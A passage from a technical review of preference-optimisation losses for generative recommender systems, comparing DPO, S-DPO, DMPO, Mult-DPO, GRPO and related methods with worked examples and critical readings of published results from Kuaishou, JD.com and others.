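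−log σ(f(u, i) − f(u, j)) + λ‖Θ‖²

Here f is the model's score for an item and Θ stands for all the model's weights. Rendle and colleagues trained two models this way. In one of them, matrix factorisation, each user and each item has a short list of numbers, and the score comes from multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The term λ‖Θ‖² pulls the weights towards zero to limit overfitting.

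The loss is a smooth stand-in for the AUC (area under the curve), which is the share of such pairs that the model orders correctly. The AUC counts each pair as either right or wrong, so it gives no gradient for training.

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, point out that DPO has the same form as BPR when the reference model is uniform. The DPO margin is

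β log(π(i)/π(j)) − β log(π_ref(i)/π_ref(j))

If the reference model gives both items the same probability, the second term is zero. The loss is then the BPR loss, with β log π as the score and no penalty on the weights.

With a trained reference, the two losses weight pairs differently. Suppose β = 1 and the reference gives the negative item ten times the probability of the winner. At the start of training, BPR would give this pair a weight of 0.91, while DPO gives it 0.5, as it does every pair. Once the policy gives the two items equal probability, the weight is 0.5 under BPR and 0.09 under DPO. DPO's weight depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference, but the recommender sorts items by the policy's probabilities, so DPO's updates can fade before the order is right.

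DPO's reference model preserves what the model learned in supervised fine-tuning. BPR's penalty pulls a matrix factorisation model's weights towards zero, where every item has the same score. A DPO reference is normally a working recommender, so staying close to it harms the ranking less.

### The probability of a title or a code

DPO needs no approximation like the denoising error in a language-model recommender, because an item's title is text and its probability is the product of its token probabilities. If the model gives "Roman" a probability of 0.02 and then "Holiday" 0.9, the film *Roman Holiday* has a probability of 0.018. Long titles tend to get lower probabilities because their products include more numbers below one. The reference model has the same tendency, so the effect largely cancels in the DPO loss, but it can still distort a ranking based on the policy's raw probabilities.

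Other recommenders replace the title with a short code. *APAO* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each item's description into a vector. A clustering procedure then turns the vector into four symbols, each refining the ones before it. The recommender generates these symbols in order, and the item's probability is again the product of their probabilities.

Computing that product for every item in a large catalogue is slow, so these systems usually use beam search, which keeps only the most probable beginnings at each step, for example the top 20. This can discard a good item if its first symbol is improbable. Suppose an item's first symbol has a probability of 0.01 and the other three have 0.9 each, which gives the item 0.0073. Another first symbol with a probability of 0.04 may be split evenly among 50 items, leaving each with 0.0008. If 20 such symbols fill the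 beam, the search drops the best item after one step.

DPO and its variants compare only complete items, so their losses do nothing specific to keep the right item's beginning in the beam.

### S-DPO: one winner against several negatives

Chen and colleagues' method, Softmax-DPO (S-DPO), compares the winner with several negative items at once. It starts from the Plackett–Luce model, in which the chance of picking an item next is proportional to exp(r), where r is the item's reward.

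S-DPO needs the probability that the winner w comes first, whatever the order of the others. This is the sum of the probabilities of all rankings that begin with w. Each of them contains the same factor for the first choice. The remaining factors describe a ranking of the negatives alone, and over all possible orders they add up to one. Only the first factor is left:

P(w comes first) = exp(r(w)) / [exp(r(w)) + sum over negatives l of exp(r(l))]

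S-DPO then replaces each reward with β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z, as DPO does. Every term in the fraction contains the factor exp(β log Z), so Z cancels for any number of items. Writing r for the implicit reward from here on, the loss is

loss = −log P(w comes first) = log(1 + sum over l of exp(r(l) − r(w)))

With a single negative, this is the ordinary DPO loss.

The gradient raises the winner's log probability with a weight of β × (1 − P). It lowers the negatives' log probabilities with the same total weight, split among them in proportion to exp(r(l)), so negatives with a higher implicit reward get a larger share.

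Suppose β = 1, the winner's implicit reward is 1.0, and three negatives have rewards of 0.5, −0.5 and −1.0. The exponentials are 2.718, 1.649, 0.607 and 0.368, which add up to 5.341. The winner comes first with probability 2.718/5.341 = 0.509, and the loss is 0.675. The downward push on the negatives is split into shares of 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140, with the largest share going to the negative with the highest reward.

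Chen and colleagues call such rivals hard negatives and describe them as items the recommender is more likely to choose. This is accurate only if the reference model gives all items nearly equal probabilities, because implicit reward measures how much an item's probability has risen since training began. At the first update all the rewards are zero, so an item that the fine-tuned model already ranks near the top gets no more weight than one near the bottom.

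They also report that the validation loss falls faster and further with S-DPO than with DPO. This is partly due to the formula. With K negatives, the loss starts at log(K + 1), which is 0.693 for one negative and 1.386 for three, so it has further to fall when there are more negatives. The gradient also starts with a larger weight, K/(K + 1), which is 0.5 for one negative and 0.75 for three.

### The 2024 experiments

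Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the Goodreads (books), LastFM (music artists) and MovieLens (films) datasets. They first trained it on the correct titles alone and then applied S-DPO. The table gives the hit rate, the share of test cases in which the model chose the right item. LLaRA, the strongest earlier method in the test, fine-tunes a language model with added signals from a conventional recommender.

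| Method | Goodreads | LastFM | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaRA | 0.529 | 0.451 | 0.474 |
| DPO, one negative | 0.638 | 0.634 | 0.495 |
| DPO, three negatives | 0.663 | 0.641 | 0.495 |
| S-DPO, three negatives | 0.666 | 0.648 | 0.526 |
| S-DPO, main results | 0.661 | 0.663 | 0.526 |

S-DPO beat LLaRA by a wide margin on Goodreads and LastFM, but plain DPO with one negative also beat it by most of that margin. When DPO received the same three negatives as separate pairs, S-DPO's lead over DPO shrank to 0.003 on Goodreads, 0.006 on LastFM and 0.032 on MovieLens. Only a tenth of the 943 user histories in MovieLens were used for testing, and the scores match 50 correct answers out of 95 for S-DPO and 47 for DPO. On Goodreads, with about 600 test cases, the difference is about two correct answers.

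S-DPO saves computation by scoring the winner only once. With three negatives, it scores four titles instead of the six in three separate pairs.

On LastFM, the hit rate kept rising as Chen and colleagues increased the number of negatives from one to 15. They stopped there because of the computation required. They also tried five values of β between 0.1 and 5. A low β damaged what the model had learned in fine-tuning, so it more often gave answers that weren't on the list of candidates. A high β kept it from learning the ranking. They chose β = 1, ten times the 0.1 in the earlier text examples.

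The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of loss. On LastFM, Mistral-7B reached a hit rate of 0.783 after supervised fine-tuning alone, well above the best S-DPO result with Llama 2. Further training gave 0.742 with DPO and 0.782 with S-DPO using eight negatives. Mistral therefore gained nothing from S-DPO on this dataset, although Chen and colleagues write that S-DPO consistently outperformed supervised fine-tuning across models.

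The main weakness of these experiments is that the model had to rank so few items. Each prompt listed the right item and 20 random items that the user had not interacted with, so guessing would succeed 4.8% of the time. A model can have a high hit rate in this test and still rank the right item poorly in the whole catalogue. Suppose 2% of the 4,500 books in the Goodreads data score higher than the right one. The chance that none of those 90 books is among 20 random candidates is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A model that ranked the right book 91st for every user would therefore match S-DPO's hit rate.

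### Averaging the negatives

Direct Multi-Preference Optimization (DMPO) also uses several negatives, but takes the average of their implicit rewards. (The image method called DMPO is unrelated.) Bai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning Large Language Model for Personalized Ranking*, give the loss as

loss = −log σ(r(w) − average of r(l) over the negatives)

The gradient lowers every negative equally, however close it is to the winner. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes each item's log probability up or down in the earlier example, with rewards of 1.0, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.0.

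| Implicit reward | S-DPO | DPO on three separate pairs, summed | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner, 1.0 | +0.491 | +0.679 | +0.209 |
| Negative, 0.5 | −0.309 | −0.378 | −0.070 |
| Negative, −0.5 | −0.114 | −0.182 | −0.070 |
| Negative, −1.0 | −0.069 | −0.119 | −0.070 |

The closest rival gets 63% of the downward push in S-DPO, 56% with separate DPO pairs and a third in DMPO. The shares for S-DPO and separate pairs are fairly similar, which may be why their hit rates were so close.

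Averaging can also hide a ranking error. If the winner's reward is 1.0 and the negatives' rewards are 2.0, −3.0 and −3.0, one negative ranks above the winner. The negatives' average reward is −1.33, so the DMPO loss is only 0.09, while the S-DPO loss is 1.32.

Bai and colleagues tested DMPO with just 100 training examples. They counted films and games that users had rated above 3 out of 5 as positives and the other rated items as negatives, so the negatives were items people had tried. Given two titles, the model had to pick the one the user would like. On MovieLens, its AUC was 70.2%, compared with 67.8% for TALLRec, a method based on supervised fine-tuning. The gap was larger on Amazon films (66.6% and 57.6%) and Amazon games (64.5% and 53.2%). Conventional recommenders stayed near 50%, the level of guessing, but 100 examples are far too few to train them. The benefit of adding negatives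 levelled off at three to five.

AUC counts every pair equally, so a model can score well without ranking the right item first. The test therefore suits a loss that averages over the negatives, and it gives little indication of how well DMPO would rank the top of a long list.

### Tests on whole catalogues

Two comparisons from 2026 rank items against the entire catalogue. In *Mult-DPO*, Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to recommend books, films and, in the Reddit-V2 dataset, answers to conversational requests for recommendations. They measured NDCG@5, which scores the first five places and gives more credit for higher ones. A right item counts as 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.39 in fifth, and the total is divided by the best possible total. The table gives the results for the 3-billion-parameter model.

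| Method | Goodreads | MovieLens-10M | Reddit-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigRec (supervised) | 0.111 | 0.075 | 0.123 |
| D³ (supervised) | 0.125 | 0.071 | 0.120 |
| DPO | 0.087 | 0.056 | 0.092 |
| DMPO | 0.093 | 0.056 | 0.098 |
| S-DPO | 0.118 | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| LiPO | 0.125 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Mult-DPO | 0.129 | 0.075 | 0.137 |

LiPO applies the pairwise loss to every combination of a liked item and a negative one. Zhu and colleagues' Mult-DPO also uses all the liked items together.

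S-DPO again beat DPO and DMPO, but the better supervised method beat S-DPO on all three datasets. The preference methods started from a fine-tuned model, so plain DPO seems to have undone some of the gains from fine-tuning. Standard errors are between 0.002 and 0.0035, so DPO's deficit is clear, but Mult-DPO's lead on the first two datasets is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues state that Mult-DPO surpasses both supervised methods, but with the smaller 0.5-billion-parameter model, BigRec scored slightly higher than Mult-DPO on MovieLens at NDCG@5 and lower at NDCG@20.

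Yu and colleagues found much the same with item codes. They trained two small recommenders of about 10 million parameters on four datasets, first with cross-entropy (the ordinary loss for predicting the next symbol) and then with each preference loss and 100 random negatives. DPO lowered NDCG@10 in all eight combinations of model and dataset, and DMPO lowered it in seven. S-DPO raised it in four and lowered it in four. S-DPO was also slower than cross-entropy, taking about 15 times as long for one pass through the data on Grocery and about 18 times as long on Yelp.

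These results are consistent with the 2024 experiments because the tasks differ. A model can learn to tell the right item from random ones without learning to tell it from the few dozen plausible candidates for the top places. Random negatives rarely include those candidates. S-DPO gives more weight to the hardest of its negatives, but random sampling may leave it with only easy ones.

Yu and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Prefix-Aware Optimization (APAO), addresses the problem with beam search. It adds a loss for each beginning of an item's code and gives more weight to whichever beginning currently has the highest loss. One version compares the right beginning with those of negative items, using the same softmax formula as S-DPO but no reference model. Another version uses no negatives. Both beat S-DPO in all eight combinations and scored about equally well, so keeping the right item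 in the beam seems to have mattered more than comparing it with other items. The version without negatives also raised a click-through measure by 0.9% in a live test on an industrial recommender.

The same experiments show how much S-DPO depends on the training before it. When Yu and colleagues combined S-DPO with cross-entropy from the start, instead of applying S-DPO afterwards, NDCG@10 on the Office dataset fell from 0.032 to 0.012 for one model. This is probably because an untrained model has learned little worth preserving, so it makes a poor reference.

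### Several right answers

S-DPO uses one preferred item per example, but a user may like many items. All of them should rank above the negatives, in any order. The Plackett–Luce probability that they do is a sum over every possible order of the liked items. With ten liked items there are 3.6 million orders, and a more efficient formula still needs about a thousand terms.

Mult-DPO replaces this sum with a simpler event. Let k be the number of liked items. Imagine drawing k items independently, each time with probability proportional to exp(r). Mult-DPO uses the probability that the draws contain each liked item exactly once and no negative:

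P = k! × product over liked items i of exp(r(i))/W

where W is the sum of exp(r) over all the items. With one liked item, this is S-DPO.

Zhu and colleagues prove that this probability is never larger than the Plackett–Luce one, so the Mult-DPO loss is an upper bound on the Plackett–Luce loss. Suppose two liked items have exponentiated scores of 3 and 2, and those of the negatives add up to 1. The Plackett–Luce probability is 0.583 and the substitute is 0.333. If the negatives add up to 20 instead, the two values are much closer, at 0.0213 and 0.0192. The bound is therefore tighter when there are many negatives or hard ones.

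Because the substitute counts repeated draws of the same item as failures, training can lower the probability of an item the user likes when it is too far ahead of another liked item. The gradient pushes a liked item up with a weight of β × (1 − k × its share of W). If two liked items have exponentials of 4 and 1, and the negatives add up to 1, the first has a share of two thirds and a weight of −β/3, so its probability falls. Having many negatives makes this less likely, since they reduce each liked item's share.

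Ratings provide more than two levels of preference. An extension of Mult-DPO ranks films by rating, from 5 down to unrated. It raised NDCG@5 on MovieLens from 0.065 to 0.073 with the smaller model. *RankGR* (2026) describes another listwise form of DPO meant to capture several levels of preference.

### CausalDPO and passing circumstances

In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO amplifies accidental patterns in the data. Their example is the COVID-19 lockdowns, when demand for medical supplies and fitness equipment rose together. A recommender trained on data from that period may suggest dumbbells to people because they bought masks. Seasons, promotions and an item's popularity can cause similar errors.

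They argue formally that if a circumstance, such as a promotion, is more common among winners than among losers, DPO learns to reward it. They also derive an upper limit on the resulting error. This limit grows with the learned reward and with the difference between the training and test conditions. The argument shows that DPO can learn the pattern, but BPR or a reward model would also learn it from the same pairs. The upper limit also doesn't show how large the error will be.

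A stronger reason to expect amplification is that recommenders often use the same purchases twice, first to fine-tune the reference model and then as the preferred items in DPO. The reference model therefore already contains the effect of any promotion, and DPO adds it again. Suppose 40% of the catalogue is on promotion, promoted items make up 60% of purchases, and promotion is otherwise unrelated to taste. The fine-tuned model learns to recommend promoted items 60% of the time. If DPO draws its negatives at random from the catalogue, then in pairs with only one promoted item, that item is the purchased one 69% of the time. The best-fitting reward for a promotion is log 2.25, or 0.81. With β = 1, the optimal DPO policy multiplies the fine-tuned model's odds of recommending a promoted item by 2.25, which raises the share of promoted items from 60% to 77%.

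CausalDPO tries to find such circumstances without labels. In each batch of training examples, it compresses the language model's internal representations and groups similar ones with a clustering algorithm. Each example then belongs partly to every group, depending on its distance from the group's centre. With two groups at distances of 1 and 2, for example, it belongs 73% to the nearer one. The training loss is

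DPO loss + λ × difference between the policy's outputs across groups

The penalty measures difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are the same. It is meant to make the policy rely on preferences that hold in every group.

Zhao and colleagues tested four kinds of change between training and test data and report an average improvement of 17.17% across four measures. The method depends on the groups reflecting circumstances rather than taste. If one group likes horror films and another likes musicals, making the policy behave alike in both would remove the differences a recommender should learn. The clustering provides no direct way to distinguish groups based on circumstances from groups based on taste.

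### When the recommender is a diffusion model

A diffusion model can also be the recommender. Each item is a vector. The model receives the user's history and a noisy version of the next item's vector, and learns to recover the clean one. To make a recommendation, it starts from pure noise and generates a vector for an ideal next item. The system then sorts the catalogue by how well each item's vector matches the generated one.

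Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Diffusion for Recommendation*, observe that earlier models of this kind often learned only from items that users had chosen, so the generated vector could land close to items they would not want. Their method, PreferDiff, starts from BPR and uses log probabilities as the scores:

loss = −log σ(log p(i) − log p(j))

This is DPO with β = 1 and a constant reference. The probabilities are as hard to compute as those of images, so PreferDiff replaces them with denoising errors:

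loss = −log σ(−[error(i) − error(j)])

The resulting loss closely resembles Diffusion-DPO without a reference model. Liu and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on the original loss, but this isn't guaranteed, because denoising errors give only a lower bound on each log probability. Underestimating the chosen item's probability raises the loss, as an upper bound requires, but underestimating the negative item's probability lowers it.

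To avoid denoising many negatives separately, PreferDiff averages their vectors and denoises only the average. Liu and colleagues justify this by assuming that the network is a convex function, which neural networks generally are not. They also suggest that users tend to dislike categories more than single items. But the negatives are the next items of other users in the same batch, and the average of a large, mixed batch probably represents a typical item rather than any category.

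The ranking loss alone made training unstable. Liu and colleagues attribute this to too much emphasis on ranking at the expense of generating the next item accurately. As with images, a loss that depends only on the difference between two errors can fall while both errors rise. PreferDiff therefore adds the ordinary denoising loss on the chosen item:

λ × denoising loss + (1 − λ) × ranking loss

PreferDiff worked best with λ at 0.4 or 0.6. It measures error by the angle between vectors instead of the squared distance, because the final ranking depends on how closely their directions match.

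The next table shows the effect of each of the two changes separately on three Amazon review datasets. It gives Recall@5, the share of cases in which the right item ranked in the top five of the whole catalogue. Without either change, PreferDiff is the same as DreamRec, an earlier diffusion recommender.

| Version | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change (DreamRec) | 1.55% | 4.06% | 4.40% |
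| Negatives only | 1.80% | 3.93% | 4.58% |
| Angle only | 1.65% | 4.15% | 4.45% |
| Both (PreferDiff) | 1.85% | 4.29% | 4.73% |

Adding negatives improved recall by 12%, 3% and 6% when error was measured by angle. With squared distance, negatives lowered recall on Beauty, so their benefit depends partly on the error measure. PreferDiff took about 8 minutes to train on Beauty, compared with 15 for DreamRec.

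PreferDiff led the conventional recommenders by much more, but that comparison is less even. Liu and colleagues gave the conventional models vectors of 64 numbers and the diffusion models longer ones, arguing that only diffusion models benefit much from longer vectors. PreferDiff performs much worse with short vectors.

PreferGrow, the model in *Fading to Grow* (2025), corrupts a user's preference by replacing the preferred item with other items from the catalogue instead of using noisy vectors. This replacement is similar to negative sampling. The model then learns the ratios between the probabilities that a user will interact with different items.

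## Turning user behaviour into preference pairs

Every loss for ranking one item above many needs negative items, and tests like those of Yu and colleagues draw them at random from the catalogue. Random sampling is convenient, but the user may never have seen the sampled items, and so can't be assumed to have rejected them. A recommender's log contains few real comparisons, so developers have to build preference pairs from behaviour that often has several possible explanations.

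### What the log leaves out

For each request, a typical log records the list the recommender showed, the items the user clicked, and what followed, such as viewing time or a purchase. It doesn't record where the user looked or include items the recommender didn't show. If an item has no click, the user may have noticed and skipped it, missed it on the page, or never been shown it. Disliked items are different because the user has often responded to them, by clicking and then leaving within seconds, giving a low rating or pressing "not interested".

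Suppose a film app shows the list A, B, C, D, E, F. The user opens A, stops after two minutes and presses "not interested". They skip B, open C and watch it to the end. They may not have scrolled down to D, E and F. The catalogue also contains thousands of films that weren't on the list, including a blockbuster G, a film H that the recommender ranked just below the six it showed, and an obscure documentary K. The table shows the pairs each choice of negatives would produce, with C as the winner.

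| Source of negatives | Pairs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit dislikes | C over A | Few users give this feedback |
| Skipped items | C over B | The user may have skipped B because they had already seen it |
| All unclicked items on the list | C over B, D, E and F | The user may not have noticed D, E or F |
| Random items | C over K | The pair is probably too easy to teach much |
| Popular items | C over G | The user may like G as much as other people do |
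| Hard negatives, which the recommender scores highly | C over H | The user may like H too |
| The model's own wrong answers | C over any other title it generates, perhaps H | The "wrong" answer may be a good suggestion |

A program that counted every click as a preference would also produce the pair A over B, although A is the only film the user explicitly disliked. To separate skipped items from unnoticed ones, developers can count an item as skipped only if the user clicked on something below it. Here, that rule counts B as skipped, but not D, E or F.

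### How negatives change the learned reward

Negatives affect what DPO learns as much as winners do. For a given user, let p(i) be the share of winners that are item i, and q(i) the share of negatives that are item i. If the training program draws the two independently, "i over j" occurs in proportion to p(i)q(j), and "j over i" in proportion to p(j)q(i). The Bradley–Terry model fits these proportions exactly when

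r(i) = log(p(i)/q(i)) + constant

With random negatives, q is the same for every item, so the reward is log p(i). This leads to exposure bias, in which items get higher rewards for being shown more often, even if users don't like them more. Suppose a user clicks on two films 10% of the times each is shown, but the old recommender showed one of them ten times as often. That film gets ten times as many clicks, so its reward is higher by log 10, or 2.3. As with promotions, DPO adds this to a reference model that already reflects the same clicks, so with β = 1 the optimal policy makes that film a hundred times as likely as the other.

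Negatives taken from items that the user saw but didn't click avoid this second helping of exposure. If the recommender showed item i e(i) times and the user clicked on it with probability c(i), then p(i) is proportional to e(i)c(i) and q(i) to e(i)(1 − c(i)). The exposure cancels:

r(i) = log(c(i)/(1 − c(i))) + constant

The two films now get the same reward, although the reference model still gives a higher probability to the one with more exposure. If the user notices one of the films only a fifth of the time, and unnoticed showings count as skips, its measured click rate falls from 10% to 2% and its reward falls by 1.7. These pairs provide no direct information about films that the recommender never showed.

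If the program draws negatives in proportion to each item's overall popularity, the reward measures how much more often this user chooses an item than other users do. In the earlier example, this would remove the extra reward of 0.81 for promoted items, because they would make up 60% of both the negatives and the purchases. But a blockbuster would then get no reward for a user who likes it exactly as much as everyone else does.

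When the negatives are the reference model's own answers, their distribution q equals π_ref, and with β = 1 the optimal policy is p, the distribution of users' choices. DPO then corrects the differences between what the model suggests and what the user chose, which is one reason researchers have tried self-play to reduce popularity bias. But the clicks in p still reflect what the old recommender showed.

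### False negatives and noisy pairs

A false negative is an item that training treats as rejected although the user would have liked it. If a user would like 100 films out of 10,000, a random negative is false 1% of the time. If six of the recommender's top 20 suggestions are among those 100 films, a hard negative drawn from the top 20 is false 30% of the time. Hard negatives are false more often as the recommender improves, and these errors affect the films that are most important to rank highly. Measuring the real rate would require showing users the items treated as rejected.

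Explicit dislikes, such as the low ratings in Bai and colleagues' test of DMPO, largely avoid this problem. But their coverage is limited, since people mostly rate things they chose to try.

Another option is to keep doubtful pairs but limit their influence. Conservative DPO (cDPO) assumes that a fraction ε of the labels are the wrong way round:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(margin) − ε log σ(−margin)

With ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the modelled preference is 0.9, so training stops widening the margin at about 2.2. A fixed ε smooths every pair equally, whether the rejected item is a random documentary or the recommender's second choice. *RosePO* (Liao, He and colleagues, 2024) instead varies the smoothing between pairs, using a separate model to predict how uncertain each preference is. It also selects some of the rejected items to counter biases such as popularity. Varying the smoothing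 fits the problem better than a fixed ε, but the model that predicts uncertainty has also learned from user behaviour, so exposure bias can affect its predictions.

### Nobody compares two lists

The problem is harder when the recommender generates a whole list, because a user sees only one list per request and has no second one to compare it with. *DeGRe* (Song, Sang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose and order six items from 12 candidates on Taobao Flash Shopping. There are 665,280 possible lists, and the log contains the user's reaction to one of them.

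A simple workaround is to take the list the user saw, move the clicked items to the top and treat the result as the better list. Song and colleagues object that this ignores how items affect one another. A user who clicked on a phone case because a phone appeared just above it might not click on the case if it were moved to the top.

A score for a whole list also doesn't show which choices made it good. A DPO margin for a list has the same limitation because it sums the log ratios of all the items. Song and colleagues therefore trained an evaluator to predict the number of clicks after each successive item. A search guided by the evaluator finds promising lists, including ones no user has seen, and a smaller generator learns to reproduce them.

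For 89% of requests, DeGRe generated a list that scored in the top 1% of 10,000 random lists, according to a separate learned evaluator. GReF, a method that uses DPO, did so for 16%. A version of DeGRe trained only on lists that users had seen also reached 16%, so most of the gain came from searching beyond those lists. However, a learned model judged the results, and such models often make mistakes. DeGRe's own evaluator, the most accurate of the four tested, put two lists in the right order only 71% of the time.

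### OneRec and the return of the reward model

*OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses DPO to train a model that generates lists of videos for Kuaishou, a short-video platform with hundreds of millions of daily users. The model represents each video as a three-symbol code and generates a list of five videos at a time. It first learns from good sessions, such as those where the user watched at least five videos or liked and shared some of them.

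To create pairs, Deng and colleagues trained a reward model on the logs. It takes a user's history and a list, combines information from all the videos on the list, and predicts the viewing time and the chances of a view, a follow and a like. It can score lists that no user has seen. For a random 1% of training examples, the current recommender generates 128 lists by beam search. The highest-scoring list becomes the winner and the lowest-scoring list becomes the loser. The recommender then trains on this pair with the DPO loss, alongside the ordinary loss for predicting the next symbol. Its previous version serves as the reference, and the process repeats. Deng and colleagues call this Iterative Preference Alignment (IPA).

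IPA's loss is reward-free, but the recommender learns which of its lists users would prefer entirely from the reward model's predictions, and that model was trained on lists chosen by an older system. Each losing list is the lowest-scoring of 128, so it is probably the easiest of them to reject, although Deng and colleagues call the losers hard negatives because the recommender assigns them high probability.

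The table gives offline results for the 1-billion-parameter model, as average and maximum predicted scores. S-DPO is the method with several negatives, and rDPO is another method for noisy labels.

| Training | Watch time, average | Watch time, maximum | Likes, average | Likes, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0.099 | 0.153 | 0.036 | 0.066 |
| DPO | 0.101 | 0.160 | 0.035 | 0.064 |
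| cDPO | 0.099 | 0.155 | 0.036 | 0.065 |
| rDPO | 0.101 | 0.156 | 0.036 | 0.066 |
| S-DPO | 0.102 | 0.158 | 0.036 | 0.066 |
| IPA | 0.103 | 0.193 | 0.040 | 0.120 |

These scores come from the reward model that picked IPA's pairs, so they favour IPA. Even so, its average watch-time score rose by only 3%, well within the reported uncertainty. The large gains are in the maximum scores. Neither method for noisy labels beat plain DPO on watch time.

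The online test is better evidence because it measured what users did. Deng and colleagues gave OneRec 1% of the traffic on Kuaishou's main page and compared it with the existing system, which chooses videos in several stages.

| Model | Total watch time | Average view duration |
|---|---|---|
| OneRec, 0.1 billion parameters | +0.57% | +4.26% |
| OneRec, 1 billion parameters | +1.21% | +5.01% |
| OneRec, 1 billion parameters, with IPA | +1.68% | +6.56% |

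Preference training added 0.47 percentage points of watch time, not much less than the 0.64 points from making the model ten times larger. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that OneRec had weaknesses online in likes and similar interactions, where the reward model had predicted the largest gain. This suggests that the reward model predicted likes poorly.

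Using IPA on 5% of examples instead of 1% took five times as much computation to generate lists and brought little further gain. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) presents OneSug as an extension of the same idea. OneSug suggests search queries and uses graded feedback instead of a simple split into winners and losers.

### From pairs to groups

Four months later, the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) described a new model that generates single videos rather than lists and is trained with a variant of GRPO rather than DPO. For 1% of users, the model generates 512 videos, and a reward model gives each one a "P-Score", which combines several predicted reactions.

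The OneRec team argue that a model trained only on videos users have seen cannot get past the limits of the system that chose those videos. They favour reinforcement learning because it lets the model learn from its own suggestions and gives it finer information about preferences. The first reason doesn't distinguish reinforcement learning from IPA, which also trained on the model's own output. The second is a better reason, since IPA generated 128 lists and used only two.

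The change caused new problems. GRPO scales each update by the ratio of an item's new probability to its old one, and for items with a negative advantage this ratio can grow until training becomes unstable. OneRec's variant, Early Clipped GRPO, limits the ratio. Pushing down low-scoring videos also made the model worse at generating valid codes, meaning codes that belong to a video. Most possible codes don't, and after reinforcement learning fewer than half of the generated codes were valid. The team attributes this to negative updates, which shift probability towards the model's most probable code until other valid codes are about as improbable as invalid ones. Adding a reward for valid codes, applied to five randomly chosen outputs, raised the valid share to 95% and increased watch time by 0.30% online.

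OneRec also used the reward model to choose among the generated videos before users saw them. With this step, time spent in the Kuaishou app was 0.54% higher than under the old system, compared with 0.01% higher without it.

Two months later, the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) gave reasons for relying less on the reward model. Scoring new samples took so much computation that it covered only 1% of users, and the policy could exploit the reward model's flaws. Once OneRec was fully deployed, users were reacting to its own suggestions, so their behaviour could supply the reward directly. Online, rewards from user behaviour raised time in the app by 0.299%, compared with 0.269% for the reward model. This gap of 0.03 points is weak evidence that real feedback works better, since the first technical report treats a change of 0.1% as statistically significant.

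### A direct comparison of DPO and GRPO

*OneMall* (2026), which describes Kuaishou's shopping recommender, compares DPO and GRPO on the same model. The recommender generates 768 candidates, and the platform's ranking model scores them on predicted clicks, purchases and sales value. DPO takes the highest-scoring candidate as the winner and lower-scoring ones as losers, while GRPO uses the scores of the group. The table gives the average combined score of the recommender's top candidates.

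| Candidates | No preference training | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 0.2493 | 0.2543 | 0.2607 |
| Top 100 | 0.1147 | 0.1169 | 0.1177 |
| Top 500 | 0.0463 | 0.0470 | 0.0476 |

DPO achieved 44% of GRPO's gain for the top 10 and 73% for the top 100. OneMall suggests that GRPO does better because it learns how good each candidate is relative to the whole group, whereas DPO learns only which of two candidates is better. This is plausible, but the ranking model seems to have supplied both the training signal and the test scores, so GRPO may just be better at raising that model's score.

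The DPO baseline may also have been weak. The printed loss is −σ(margin) instead of −log σ(margin), which may just be a misprint. If the training code used the printed formula, DPO started with half its usual gradient, and the pairs it ranked most wrongly had almost no effect on training.

### Sparse clicks and unreliable rankers

Real clicks make a poor reward on their own because they are rare. The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) explains that an earlier version rewarded the model for recovering items that the user went on to choose. Often every output in a group got the same reward, so all the advantages were zero and the model learned nothing from that group. DPO would have had no pair to learn from either. The new version uses a ranking model's predicted click score, which almost always differs between outputs, and counts it only if the output passes thresholds for relevance, diversity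 and length.

*Recommendation as Generation* (2026), which combines recommendation with personalised video generation, adds predicted engagement to real clicks and purchases for the same reason, and because real feedback arrives late. *OxygenREC* (2025) describes a shopping recommender that uses the reward of the item the user actually chose as the threshold for labelling generated items good or bad. This is meant to limit reward hacking.

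These systems depend on the ranking model being right about items that users have rarely seen. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. They compared where the recommender and the ranking model placed the item each user chose among 50 candidates. The recommender's average position for that item was 15.8 and the ranking model's was 15.3, so the ranking model was barely more accurate. With 128 candidates it was slightly less accurate, which Xu and colleagues attribute to exposure bias.

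The ranking model seemed much more useful in hard cases, where the recommender had placed the right item outside the top third. It moved the item up from an average position of 30.1 to 18.7. But some of this gain comes from selecting cases where the right item started low. A random order would put it at 25.5 on average, so shuffling the candidates would have gained about 4.6 of those 11.4 places.

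AdaGRPO always trains on the item the user chose. It adds the GRPO loss only if the case is hard and the ranking model places the right item near the top and unrelated items near the bottom. The table shows how often the right item was among the top ten at the end of training and how often the model generated invalid items.

| Training | Right item in top 10 | Invalid items |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 11.01% | 0.08% |
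| GRPO | 10.39% | 0.89% |
| GRPO and supervised loss | 11.06% | 0.59% |
| AdaGRPO | 11.63% | 0.27% |

GRPO alone raised the ranking model's scores but made the recommender less accurate. AdaGRPO's lead over the mixed loss is less certain than the table suggests. When Xu and colleagues split the test cases into five equal groups by difficulty, the lead averaged only 0.05 percentage points across the groups, not 0.57.

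### Learning from a teacher

Yi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation*, use distillation instead of rewards. They argue that supervised training, DPO and GRPO all supervise only one symbol at each step of an item's code. In distillation, a teacher model gives a probability for every possible symbol, and the recommender (the student) learns to match those probabilities. On-policy distillation does this on codes that the student itself generates.

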